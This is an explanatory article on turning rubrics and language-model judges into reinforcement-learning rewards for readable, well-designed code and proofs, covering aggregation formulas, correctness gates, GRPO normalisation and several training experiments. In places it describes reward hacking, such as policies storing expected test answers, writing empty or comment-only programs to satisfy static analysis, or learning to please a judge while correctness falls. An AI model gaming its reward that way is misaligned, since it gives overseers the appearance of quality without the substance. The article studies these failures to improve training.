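# Language-model judges and written rubrics as rewards for readable, well-designed code and proofs

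## What do tests and proof checkers leave ungraded?

Machines can check much of what programmers and mathematicians write. A programmer writes unit tests, short programs that run one piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected answers. A mathematician can write a proof in Lean, a formal language whose kernel, a small program, checks every step against the rules of logic. Neither check needs a human reader. Language models now write a great deal of code and a growing number of proofs, and their developers use the same checks to train them.

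The training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model being trained (the policy) produces many attempts at a task. A program scores each attempt, and an update to the model then makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. When the score comes from tests or the Lean kernel, it is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In *ProofJudge*, Caldwell (2026) credits this approach, called reinforcement learning from verifiable reward, with improving models' ability to write Lean proofs. The score takes little compute and does not depend on anyone's taste. But an elegant solution and a barely tolerable one earn the same reward if both pass, so training favors the elegant one only if its style happens to make a pass more likely.

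Tests only sample a program's behaviour, so a program that only stored the expected answers would pass them. The kernel checks every step of a proof and rejects any false one, but a person must still confirm that the formal statement matches what its author intended.

### Two functions that pass the same tests

Suppose a shop adds up the prices in an order, takes 10 off for members, and charges 5 for shipping if the result is below 50. Four unit tests might look like this:

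```python
assert order_total([30, 40], False) == 70
assert order_total([20, 10], False) == 35
assert order_total([30, 40], True) == 60
assert order_total([30, 25], True) == 50
```

A clear version of the function passes them:

```python
MEMBER_DISCOUNT = 10
SHIPPING_FEE = 5
FREE_SHIPPING_FROM = 50

def order_total(prices, is_member):
    goods = sum(prices)
    if is_member:
        goods -= MEMBER_DISCOUNT
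    shipping = 0 if goods >= FREE_SHIPPING_FROM else SHIPPING_FEE
    return goods + shipping
```

So does a tangled one:

```python
def order_total(p, m):
    t = 0
    for i in range(len(p)):
        t = t + p[i]
    if m:
        if t - 10 >= 50:
            return t - 10
        else:
            return t - 5
    else:
        if t < 50:
            return t + 5
        return t
```

The two functions always return the same total for whole-number prices, so more tests of this kind would not distinguish them. A person who has to work on the code will quickly notice the difference. The tangled version's `t - 5` combines a discount of 10 with a fee of 5, but the code doesn't explain this. If the shop raises its shipping fee to 6, the programmer edits one line in the clear version. In the tangled version, the programmer must change `t + 5` to `t + 6` and `t - 5` to `t - 4`. A hurried programmer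 who changes every 5 to a 6 will charge members 2 less than they owe.

Readability is how easily a reader follows the text, and design quality is how easily its parts can be changed and reused. They often occur together, but code or a proof can have one without the other. For example, better names and a comment beside `t - 5` would make the tangled function readable enough, but the shipping fee would still appear in two places.

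### Two proofs of one fact

Proofs raise a further question, which Lange (2016), in *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs*, illustrates with the digits 1 to 9 on a calculator keypad. Writing the three digits of any row, column or main diagonal forwards and then backwards gives a six-digit number, such as 123321 from the bottom row. The eight lines, each read in either direction, give sixteen such numbers, all divisible by 37.

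One proof divides each number by 37 and finds no remainder: 123321 is 37 × 3333, 741147 is 37 × 20031, and so on through the list. It is a valid proof by exhaustion, meaning that it covers every case separately. Another proof starts from the fact that the three digits always climb or fall in equal steps, so that they have the form a, a + d, a + 2d. The six-digit number is therefore

10⁵a + 10⁴(a + d) + 10³(a + 2d) + 10²(a + 2d) + 10(a + d) + a.

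Collecting terms gives 111111a + 12210d, which equals 1221(91a + 10d), and 1221 is 3 × 11 × 37. The same algebra explains all sixteen cases and also covers numbers that don't come from a line of keys, such as 135531.

The Lean kernel would accept a formal version of either proof, but only the algebraic one has the third quality, explanatory value, which means that it shows why its theorem holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008) traces this idea to Aristotle, who distinguished demonstrations "of the fact" from demonstrations "of the reasoned fact". The concern also applies beyond toy examples. The known proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours suffice to colour any flat map so that neighbours differ, uses a computer to check a very large number of cases. D'Alessandro, in *Explanation in Mathematics*, cites the graph theorist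 Paul Seymour, who finds the proof unsatisfying and would still like to know the real reason why the theorem is true. D'Alessandro argues that proofs by exhaustion list cases without showing what they have in common, as a good explanation would.

A proof can be readable without being explanatory. Anyone who can divide can follow the sixteen divisions, and some readers will find them easier than the algebra.

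Formal proofs also have a design. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, accepts new material only after human review, and its reviewers ask for much more than validity. According to Caldwell, they look at naming, structure and how generally the author has stated each lemma (an auxiliary result), and above all at whether the proof breaks into pieces that later work can use. Adding a valid but monolithic proof harms such a library in roughly the same way that the tangled function harms the shop's code.

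### Who bears the cost

The evidence on the effects of this gap comes from human reviewers, surveys and first-hand accounts, not from training experiments. The closest to a direct measurement is METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark where models fix real bugs in open-source projects and automatic tests check the fixes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers, who decide which changes are merged into a project's code, to review 296 patches by five models without knowing who or what had written them. Even after METR adjusted for noise in the maintainers' decisions, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

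Maintainers rejected only part of that half for poor quality, such as verbose code or disregard of the project's standards. They rejected other patches for breaking something else or failing to fix the fault, so tests miss errors as well as poor quality. The models also had one attempt each and no feedback, unlike human contributors, and the newest model dates from late 2025. METR does not read the result as a limit on what models can do.

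Carter (2026), in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, reports a Linux Foundation survey in which 64% of maintainers of large projects said that AI-assisted contributions had lengthened their reviews. Carter describes submissions that look clean but lack coherence, proper testing or attention to the surrounding architecture. Contributors reported spending 58% less time writing code, while the largest saving maintainers reported was about a quarter, in discussing and evaluating proposals. These are respondents' own estimates. The whole survey had 234 participants, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026), and only some of them maintain large projects.

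The imbalance is familiar to code reviewers. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026), a maintainer of Apache DataFusion, reports that the project's queue of open pull requests (proposed changes awaiting review) grew from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. One account opened twelve of them in under three hours. Writing a pull request used to take real effort, which gave reviewers some reason to put effort into reviewing it, but a pull request no longer signals that effort.

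*Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) gives the clearest case in mathematics. In early 2024 Sidharth Hariharan and Maryna Viazovska began a project to formalise Viazovska's theorem on the densest packing of spheres in eight dimensions. Volunteers joined, and the team accepted AI-written contributions after revising them to its own standard. Math Inc., a company that had contributed in November 2025 and then gone quiet, later finished the formal proof with its own AI agent. The proof checker accepted the proof, but Avigad calls the formalisation on its own "close to worthless" because nobody had doubted the theorem. The participants had wanted to understand the result better and build libraries for later work, whereas AI-generated proofs tend to be verbose and fitted narrowly to the task at hand. The leaders feared that if the company declared the project finished, nobody would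 have a reason to clean up the code.

Math Inc. has since promised to help with the revision, and Avigad reports cautious optimism. This is one episode, told by someone close to the team, but it shows that a proof can pass the checker and still leave most of the work people cared about undone. In this case, that work was left to a group of mostly early-career researchers.

### Why there is no exact check, and what takes its place

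Readability, design quality and explanatory value are hard for a machine to verify because they depend on who is reading and for what purpose. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* that a short solution may be ideal for an expert but useless to a student who is meeting the idea for the first time. Similarly, named constants are helpful in a program that a team will maintain for years but needless in a script that someone will run once.

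Experts also disagree with one another. A proof by induction shows that a statement holds for 1, and that if it holds for one whole number, it holds for the next. D'Alessandro recounts that Lange has argued such proofs never explain their theorems, while the philosopher James Brown holds that they typically do. Software reviewers' judgments vary too. When METR resubmitted 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, the maintainers reviewing them accepted only about 68%. Some of the refusals may have happened because the maintainers had to work without the usual automatic checks.

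Reviewers need some things that they can't get from the finished code, however carefully they read it. These include the reasons given for a change and a person who will answer for it later. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, treats both as part of "reviewability", which it distinguishes from correctness.

These qualities are not arbitrary, although readers have no exact procedure for recognising them. Lange found that working mathematicians largely agree on which of his example proofs are explanatory, and few programmers would prefer the tangled `order_total`.

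Human readers are too slow and too expensive to grade every attempt in a training run, so researchers use a judge, a language model that they ask to score or compare outputs. Some papers call it a verifier or a grader. The judge works from a rubric, a written list of criteria that usually carry weights. A rubric for the shop's function might give three points if each pricing rule appears in only one place, two if each variable's name describes what it holds, and one if a docstring (a description at the head of the function) states the rule. Caldwell's judge for Lean proofs scores five qualities from 1 to 10, and a program combines the scores into one number. Caldwell uses that number to evaluate proofs and leaves training on it to future work.

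Once a score of this kind is used as a training signal, it becomes a proxy reward, a stand-in for the quality people want. The risk is reward hacking, in which the policy raises the proxy reward without improving that quality, or while lowering it. For example, adding a well-written docstring to the tangled function earns it a point under the rubric above, and a judge that favors tidy prose may add more, even though the code still contains `t - 5`.

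Unit tests are proxies too, and a function can pass them by storing the expected answers instead of computing them. But a programmer can expose that trick with one new input. Readability has no equivalent test, so when a judge's score differs from a reader's opinion, someone has to decide which to believe.

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, connects the problem to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target, and argues that even good exposition can be overdone. In a proof by a human author, something like an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma usually marks the hard parts and shows the reader where to slow down. Heavy polishing removes these signs, so routine and difficult steps look equally simple, and the proof becomes easy to read but hard to learn from. A judge that rewards smoothness would give such a proof a high score.

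## How does a written rubric become a training reward?

A training run needs one number for each output the policy produces, so the rubric's written criteria have to be turned into a score. Someone writes the criteria, a judge marks each output on every criterion, and a formula combines the marks into a quality score. Another rule combines that score with the result of the correctness check, and the training algorithm uses the resulting reward to update the policy. Choices at each step can change which outputs the policy learns to produce. Researchers have compared these choices in controlled training runs mainly on medical and scientific questions. For code, the evidence comes mostly from working systems and their developers' accounts.

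### Writing and marking the criteria

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and science questions. They gave the models each question with a reference answer and asked for 7 to 20 criteria that a judge could apply without specialist knowledge. The models labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake). For a question about the solubility of boric acid, one essential criterion required the answer to identify ethanol as a better solvent than benzene.

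A coding task usually has many acceptable answers, so a reference answer is a less reliable guide. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a method for scoring patches. An AI agent explores the project as it was before the change, then writes the criteria. Any correct implementation must be able to meet them, so they can't require a particular location or approach unless the task does.

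It is simpler to use a fixed rubric for every output. In *Decomposer*, Kim, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn MIDI files, which record music note by note, into programs in the music language Strudel. Their readability reward applies the same twelve yes/no criteria to every program. Some cover formatting and structure, while others favor musical shorthand, such as chord symbols, over literal pitches. Kim and colleagues warn that these criteria may suit some music better than others and are likely to fit percussion poorly. Gunjal and colleagues tried a fixed list of four generic criteria, but it worked less well than rubrics written for each question.

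The judge then marks the output. Harbor's *Judge Criteria* documents a tool for scoring AI agents' work. The tool allows yes/no marks, points on a scale, or a number in a chosen range, and converts each to a value between 0 and 1. A 4 on a five-point readability scale becomes (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75. The judge can mark all the criteria in one call or each in a separate call, which costs more. If a call times out, the tool records a zero along with a warning. A training run that used only the score would treat that zero the same as a zero given for bad code.

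The judge doesn't need to know how much each criterion is worth. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics* withholds the weights so that they can't influence the marks.

### Turning the marks into a score

Consider a small rubric for code:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Names are clear | +2 |
| No logic is duplicated | +3 |
| Each function does one job | +3 |
| Comments merely restate the code | −2 |

The last criterion has a negative weight because it describes a fault. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that handles both kinds:

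R = [ Σ₊ wₖgₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) ] / Σ |wₖ|

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds for the output and 0 otherwise. Σ₊ adds the weights of the positively weighted criteria that hold. Negatively weighted criteria describe faults, and Σ₋ adds the absolute value of the weight for each fault the output avoids. Dividing by the sum of all the weights' absolute values keeps the result between 0 and 1, whatever the length of the rubric.

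Suppose someone gives the tangled `order_total` function better names but leaves the shipping fee in two places. The function fails only on duplication, so it scores (2 + 0 + 3 + 2)/10 = 0.7. If it also had comments that merely repeat each line, it would lose another two points and score 0.5.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses a different version of the formula, which subtracts penalties, divides by the positive weights alone and sets any negative result to 0. The renamed function would score 5/8, or 0.625, under this version.

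This score has finer steps than pass or fail. Four yes/no marks can combine in sixteen ways, which give nine different rewards under these weights. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) also gives a statistical reason to use separate criteria, which is that the judge's mistakes partly cancel in the sum if they are independent. Mistakes with a common cause do not cancel, so a judge that treats neat formatting as good design may score several criteria too high at once, and adding similar criteria won't correct this.

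When marks are graded, a criterion's effect on the reward depends on both its weight and how far apart the judge's marks for good and bad work are. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that equally weighted criteria can contribute unequally for this reason. For example, a judge might give 0.9 for good names and 0.1 for bad ones, but 0.6 for functions that stick to one job and 0.4 for functions that don't. With equal weights, naming would then change the reward four times as much.

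### A formula or an overall mark

Gunjal and colleagues call this use of a formula explicit aggregation. They compare it with implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the output and the whole rubric and gives one overall mark from 1 to 10, which a program rescales to between 0 and 1. A developer can trace a low reward from the formula to the criterion responsible. Implicit aggregation requires no numerical weights, but developers can't see how the judge balanced the criteria.

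Gunjal and colleagues used both methods to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The model produced 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. In two comparison runs without a rubric, the judge either marked answers from 1 to 10 with no reference answer or was given one. The researchers tested the trained models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Implicit aggregation did best overall, with relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond over marking without a rubric or reference.

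A second set of runs helps to locate the source of the improvement. On 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations, the scores under implicit aggregation and its rivals were:

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Reference answer only | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, made with a reference answer | 35.9% |
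| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone therefore accounts for about two thirds of the gap between the lowest and highest scores. This calls for caution about readability, where there may be no ideal version to use as a reference. The importance labels mattered little, as a run without them scored 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for the full rubric.

GPT-4o-mini also graded the final HealthBench answers, so part of the gain there may reflect that judge's preferences. The gain was much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key and so depends less on a judge's preferences.

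*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives a reason an overall mark might work better. Under a sum, an output can make up for a serious failure by meeting easier criteria. In the paper's medical runs, a policy trained on a weighted sum scored less than half as high as the untrained model on separate physician-written criteria. Having the judge score the same criteria as one list recovered nearly 40% of the loss. Grouping them so that an output had to meet every criterion in a group recovered about a third.

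The renamed `order_total` shows this problem in code, keeping 70% of the reward even though the duplicated fee may be the only fault a maintainer cares about. Harbor's tool includes stricter rules. One requires all criteria to pass, so the function would score 0. Another requires only the criteria not marked optional to pass. Under these rules, passing other criteria can't make up for failing an important one, but the policy also gets no credit for partial improvement.

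### Scoring singly or comparing pairs

A judge can also compare two outputs and pick the better one, instead of scoring each separately. An output's reward is then the share of comparisons it wins.

Comparing outputs in pairs takes more computation than scoring them individually. G outputs need G scores, but G(G − 1)/2 comparisons to cover every pair. *RewardAnything* (2025) gives the example of ten outputs, which need 45 comparisons. The 16 answers that Gunjal and colleagues sampled for each question would need 120. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on image generation, notes that judging each pair in both orders to check the judge's consistency takes even more computation.

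The extra calls can allow finer distinctions. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) had two language models judge descriptions of simulated landings and checked their judgments against a known reward. Both models were more accurate when comparing descriptions than when scoring them. The stronger judge's scores clustered at the extremes. It gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so half of the pairs derived from its scores were ties. When it ranked a group of descriptions directly, under 3% of the pairs were ties.

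But a judge is easier to distract when it compares outputs than when it scores them one at a time. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added features that a judge likes but that don't affect quality. The judge's preference between two outputs flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% when it scored outputs one at a time. A readability judge is likely to face both problems, since working solutions to the same task often differ only slightly and a needless docstring is an easy distraction to add.

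The judge can compare outputs on one criterion at a time or on the whole rubric. According to an informal analysis in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), an overall verdict gives much less information about each criterion, because the other criteria also affect the verdict. For K equally weighted criteria, the information about each one shrinks by a factor on the order of K², or about 144 for twelve criteria, the number in the Strudel rubric. For example, an overall preference for one function over another doesn't show whether its names or its structure made the difference.

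### Adding quality to correctness, or gating it

Readable code that doesn't work is of little use, so the reward has to include the tests as well. The simplest method is a weighted sum. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, whose quality score came from fixed code-checking rules instead of a judge, gave a weight of 0.2 to correct formatting, 0.3 to the share of tests passed and 0.5 to quality. The alternative is a gate, a rule that gives quality points only to outputs that have passed the correctness check. The choice can reverse the order of two outputs, even if both have perfect formatting:

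| Output | Tests passed | Quality | Weighted sum | With a gate on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished but faulty | 60% | 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Plain but correct | 100% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The weighted sum for the faulty output is 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.83. The gate removes the last term, leaving 0.38, so the correct output scores higher.

Raising the weight on tests would also fix this pair, but other faulty outputs could still outscore correct ones. Under the original weights, an output that fails one test in ten loses only 0.03, which a 0.06 improvement in quality offsets. An output that fails fewer tests needs a smaller advantage in quality to outscore a correct one.

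Hugging Face's *Rubrics*, a tutorial for the OpenEnv toolkit for building training environments, shows how to write a gate in code. A strict version adapted from it might look like this:

```python
reward = Sequential(
    Gate(CompilesRubric(), threshold=1.0),
    Gate(TestsPassRubric(), threshold=1.0),
    quality_judge,
)
```

`Sequential` runs the parts in order and stops with a reward of 0 as soon as one of them returns 0. Code that fails to compile or fails any test therefore never reaches the judge, which saves a call. This gate is harsher than the one in the table because faulty output also loses its formatting and test points.

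The choice of threshold matters as much as having a gate. The tutorial's example lets code through when half the tests pass, then adds the test and style scores with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The polished but faulty output would pass that gate and score 0.69. The correct output would score 0.85, so the weights alone would rank it higher and the gate would have no effect.

Multiplying scores is another way to build a gate. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) multiplied a pass/fail correctness score by a style score. The style score was a second model's estimate of the probability that a human had written the output, rather than a rubric score, and that model kept learning during the run. A failed test makes the product zero, so style can't compensate for it, and developers don't have to tune a weight between the two scores. In a bug-fixing experiment, accuracy rose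 from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed about as small as human ones. A policy trained on tests alone reached high accuracy but tended to rewrite programs from scratch, despite an instruction not to. Training on the style score alone produced small edits but didn't improve accuracy.

A gate provides little training signal when almost no outputs pass it. Before training, the two models Kim and colleagues used wrote Strudel programs that compiled only 6% and 19% of the time on a synthetic test set. The researchers therefore trained the models on example programs first, which raised the rates to about 60%, and then began reinforcement learning. When they skipped the training on examples with the larger model, it learned to write short lists of notes that compiled but captured little of the music.

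Their gate also covers only compilation. A program that compiles gets one score for matching the original notes and another for readability, which the training method combines with weights of 1 and 0.5. Raising the readability weight made the programs easier to read but less faithful to the music. The gate prevented readability from compensating for a program that didn't compile, but readability could still compensate for wrong notes.

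### From reward to update

A reward on its own doesn't show whether an output was good for that prompt. A score of 0.7 may be excellent on a hard task and poor on an easy one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the training method behind most of this work, deals with this by having the policy produce a group of outputs for the same prompt and comparing their rewards. Robeyns and Aitchison write out the calculation. The advantage of output i, whose reward is rᵢ, is

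Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean. The update makes an output's tokens, the word fragments it is made of, more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the effect is stronger the further the advantage is from zero. To keep the policy from changing too fast, Robeyns and Aitchison's runs gave an output no further credit for a token once the token's probability had risen to 1.28 times its previous value, with a similar limit at 0.8 times for tokens the update was making less likely. A small penalty also discouraged the policy from drifting far from a reference version of itself.

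Only differences within the group count, so when quality is the whole reward, the two versions of the rubric formula produce identical advantages for the example rubric, except when one version raises a negative score to 0.

The comparison also explains why a quality score is useful once a policy has become good at a task. If all eight outputs in a group pass every test and the reward depends only on the tests, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that for right-or-wrong rewards, the size of the update equals the group's standard deviation, which is largest when half the outputs are right and zero when all are right or all are wrong. A quality score can give the eight working functions different rewards, so that training favors the ones with higher scores.

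### When every output is equally correct

Dividing by the standard deviation can also turn trivial differences into strong training signals. Suppose that four outputs pass every test and receive style scores of 0.70, 0.72, 0.71 and 0.75. Their mean is 0.72 and their standard deviation is about 0.019, so their advantages are about −1.1, 0, −0.5 and +1.6. Scores of 0.40, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.90 would produce the same advantages, although the differences between them are ten times as large.

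For comparison, in a group where two outputs pass the tests and two fail, a pass/fail reward gives each passing output an advantage of +1. A lead of 0.03 in style can therefore affect the policy more than passing the tests does. Giving style a smaller weight doesn't help when all the outputs in a group are equally correct, because the weight shrinks the differences and the standard deviation by the same factor and cancels out.

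The same calculation applies to noise in the judge's scores. If the judge had given the first output 0.73 instead of 0.70, that output's advantage would have moved from −1.1 to about +0.2, and the update would have encouraged it instead of discouraging it. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves more generally that, under GRPO's division, the minimum noise in the update is inversely proportional to the variance of the group's rewards. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls the result an "illusory advantage" and attributes reward hacking in image generation to it.

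Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the hazard in a commercial coding model whose training also rewarded coding style. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, chose not to divide by the standard deviation because small differences in behaviour would then "get massively upweighted" when every attempt in a group is equally correct. The report doesn't show how much this choice improved the model.

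Pass/fail rewards largely escape the problem. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates that in groups of eight, the scaling stays within a factor of 1.51 of a constant, although *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that the division still favors prompts on which the outputs nearly all agree. Fractional rewards have no comparable limit. In the recommendation task in *Many Right Answers*, where the reward depended on how many of 40 people had named an item, the division could give one person's vote the same weight as all 40. One training run became unstable, but another, with a control on output length, trained normally, so the paper calls its result a worst case and not a typical outcome.

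Several changes reduce the risk. Cursor follows *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), whose Dr. GRPO variant subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The four advantages then become −0.02, 0, −0.01 and +0.03, while a pass in an evenly split group gets +0.5. The weight on style also has an effect again. *Many Right Answers* tests dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch of prompts, so that the scale doesn't depend on how uniform one group's scores are. *Pref-GRPO* replaces the single scores with pairwise preferences, which spread the rewards further apart but require extra comparisons.

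Kim and colleagues keep the division but apply it to faithfulness and readability separately before multiplying by the weights. Their weight of 0.5 on readability therefore still halves its influence when every program is equally faithful. Their yes/no criteria move the score in steps of one twelfth, which also rules out differences as small as 0.01. But one disputed mark can still have a large effect. If the judge credits one of eight otherwise equally scored programs with a single extra criterion, that program's readability advantage is about 2.6, or 1.3 after weighting.

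## What has training on code-quality scores achieved?

Training a policy on a quality score usually raises the score, but the increase can come from reward hacking rather than better code. To show that the code improved, an experiment needs a favorable assessment from a person or a measure that had no part in the reward, and evidence that the code still works. The training experiments on code vary in how well they provide both. Most of them use small open models. Some take their reward from static analysis, which measures code by fixed rules without running it, and so show what training can do without a language-model judge.

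### Tuning on a judge's preferences

In an early experiment, *CodeUltraFeedback*, Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues (2024) gathered 10,000 programming tasks and assigned each to one of five qualities, including readability and coding style. Four language models, drawn at random from a pool of 14, answered each task. GPT-3.5-Turbo then read the four answers together, rated each from 1 to 5 on the assigned quality and explained its ratings.

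The instructions for rating readability were largely about comments. Three of the four criteria mentioned comments or documentation, and the top mark required them to be comprehensive. In one published example, GPT-3.5 called a program clear but gave it a score of 2 because its comments were minimal. The complaint was fair there, since the task had asked for an illustration of each stage of the algorithm. But judging readability this way in general would reward badly organised code with long comments.

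Weyssow and colleagues used the ratings to train CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate roughly 100,000 answers written by GPT-4. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then made the highest-rated answer to each task more likely relative to the lowest-rated one. Because DPO uses a fixed set of answer pairs, the judge never scored new attempts as the model changed, whereas in reinforcement learning it would.

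Two judges then scored the model's answers to 500 held-out tasks on a scale of 1 to 10, comparing each with a reference answer by GPT-4-Turbo. The last column gives the share of HumanEval+ problems, which are short programming exercises with tests, that the model solved on its first attempt.

| Training | GPT-3.5's mark | GPT-4's mark | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.46 | 4.72 | 33.2% |
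| Fine-tuning only | 5.83 | 5.84 | 45.6% |
| DPO only | 6.79 | 5.08 | 35.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 7.08 | 5.85 | 36.7% |

Adding DPO to fine-tuning raised scores substantially when GPT-3.5 was the judge, but by only 0.01 when GPT-4 was. Neither judge is neutral, because GPT-3.5 supplied the preferences for DPO and GPT-4 wrote the fine-tuning answers, which may have biased its scores. Still, the disagreement is what one would expect if DPO had mostly taught the model to write answers that GPT-3.5 rates highly.

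Adding DPO to fine-tuning lowered the score on the HumanEval+ tests by almost nine percentage points, although the model still solved more problems than it had before either step. GPT-3.5's weakness as a judge may have contributed to the drop. When Weyssow and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate HumanEval+ solutions for correctness and usefulness, GPT-4 clearly preferred those that passed, while GPT-3.5 rated passing and failing solutions similarly.

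Two of the researchers also rated 100 answers by hand. Their ratings provide a test of the judges, but they can't confirm that tuning improved the code, because all 100 answers came from the fully tuned model.

### Rewards from static analysis

Fixed rules give the same program the same score every time, whatever its tone, but they score only what someone has written a rule for. Robeyns and Aitchison, whose weighted reward served as an example earlier, wrote a library that runs existing tools such as Pylint and MyPy, along with checks of their own. It looks for complex functions, unused code, missing docstrings, poor names, security weaknesses and slow operations inside loops. Each finding has a weight, from 0.5 for a minor remark to 10 for a critical fault. If W is the sum of the weights, the quality score is

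r = 1/(1 + W).

A program with no findings scores 1. One low-severity finding, which has a weight of 1, lowers the score to 0.5, and a second lowers it to 0.33. The reward therefore increases most when the last remaining finding is removed.

Robeyns and Aitchison found that standard exercises were too simple to show differences in quality, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new ones. They trained three small models with GRPO on 200 of these problems, once with the quality score in the reward and once without it. On held-out problems, the library's quality score and the share of tests passed changed as follows:

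| Model | Quality, without → with | Tests passed, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 0.567 → 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 0.601 → 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 0.305 → 0.217 |

The paper's conclusion that quality rose without any loss of correctness holds for the first two models but not for OLMo, which lost more than a quarter of its correctness score. The reward weights quality at 0.5 and tests at 0.3, so OLMo's gain in quality added about 0.037 to the reward and its loss in correctness subtracted about 0.026. The policy therefore received a slightly higher reward for writing tidier code that worked less often.

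To check for reward hacking, Robeyns and Aitchison showed human experts unlabeled pairs of solutions from the two Qwen models, in random order. The experts preferred the solution from the model trained with the quality reward in 78.6% of 159 comparisons (95% confidence interval about 72% to 84%). This is the best evidence in these experiments that people notice the improvement, but the quality reward did not use a language-model judge.

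The result is still narrow. It covers one model with three billion parameters, and the experts chose the better-looking program without having to change either, so the comparison did not test whether the programs would also be easier to modify. In the published example, the preferred style has type annotations, drops an unused import and returns early when the input is empty. The library checks directly for the first two, and a reader can see all three at a glance.

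*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced REAL, a method with a stricter reward. The quality score is 1 if program analysis finds no defects and 0 otherwise. The reward is a weighted average of this score and the share of tests passed, except that a program that doesn't run gets −1. For security, the analysis traces whether unchecked user input can reach a sensitive operation such as a database query. For maintainability, it uses MyPy to find missing type annotations and mismatched types.

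The tests were essential because, in early runs that rewarded quality alone, the policy learned to write empty programs or programs made only of comments, in which the analysis found no faults. So replacing a judge with fixed rules doesn't eliminate reward hacking.

Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters with both parts in the reward. They used PPO, an older algorithm that compares each attempt's reward with a learned prediction instead of a group average. On tasks involving database queries, REAL produced the largest share of programs that were both correct and free of detected defects at every model size. On a broader set of security tasks, it did best at the two larger sizes, but supervised fine-tuning on safe solutions did slightly better with the smallest model.

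In this evaluation, a program counts as good when the same kind of detector that supplied the reward finds no fault. That is reasonable for security holes, where the detector's finding is close to the fault itself, but much less convincing for maintainability. If someone declared the types of the inputs and output in the first line of the tangled `order_total`, MyPy would report no errors, and the function would receive the full quality reward with `t - 5` still in place.

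### Grading the steps an agent takes

These rewards apply to a finished program. A coding agent may take dozens of steps to write one, searching files, editing them and running commands, and a reward based on tests gives a careful search and a lucky one the same score if the resulting programs do equally well on the tests. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) at ByteDance's Seed group trained Seed-OSS-36B using a judge that graded the steps.

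At each step, the agent proposes several possible actions. The judge scores each from 0 to 4 on four equally weighted criteria:

- whether it follows a recommended workflow, which includes reproducing the bug
- how much useful information it yields
- whether it builds on what the agent has already found
- whether it avoids careless errors and repetition

The agent carries out the highest-scoring action and the process repeats. Huang and colleagues keep an attempt only if the final patch passes the tests, then fine-tune the model on 500 of the kept attempts. The judge is therefore used only to select training examples, and the researchers leave to future work its use as a reward in reinforcement learning.

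The results on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real bug fixes, were:

| How Huang and colleagues chose the training attempts | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No further training | 28.0% |
| Tests only | 36.6% |
| Tests, and the judge picks from 3 actions | 39.3% |
| Tests, and the judge picks from 5 actions | 42.6% |

Versions in which the judge compared stretches of five or seven steps instead of single actions reached about 40%. With five candidate actions, the share of the agent's attempts containing an avoidable error, such as opening a file that doesn't exist, fell from 32.7% to 27.8%, and the average number of steps fell from 35 to 32.

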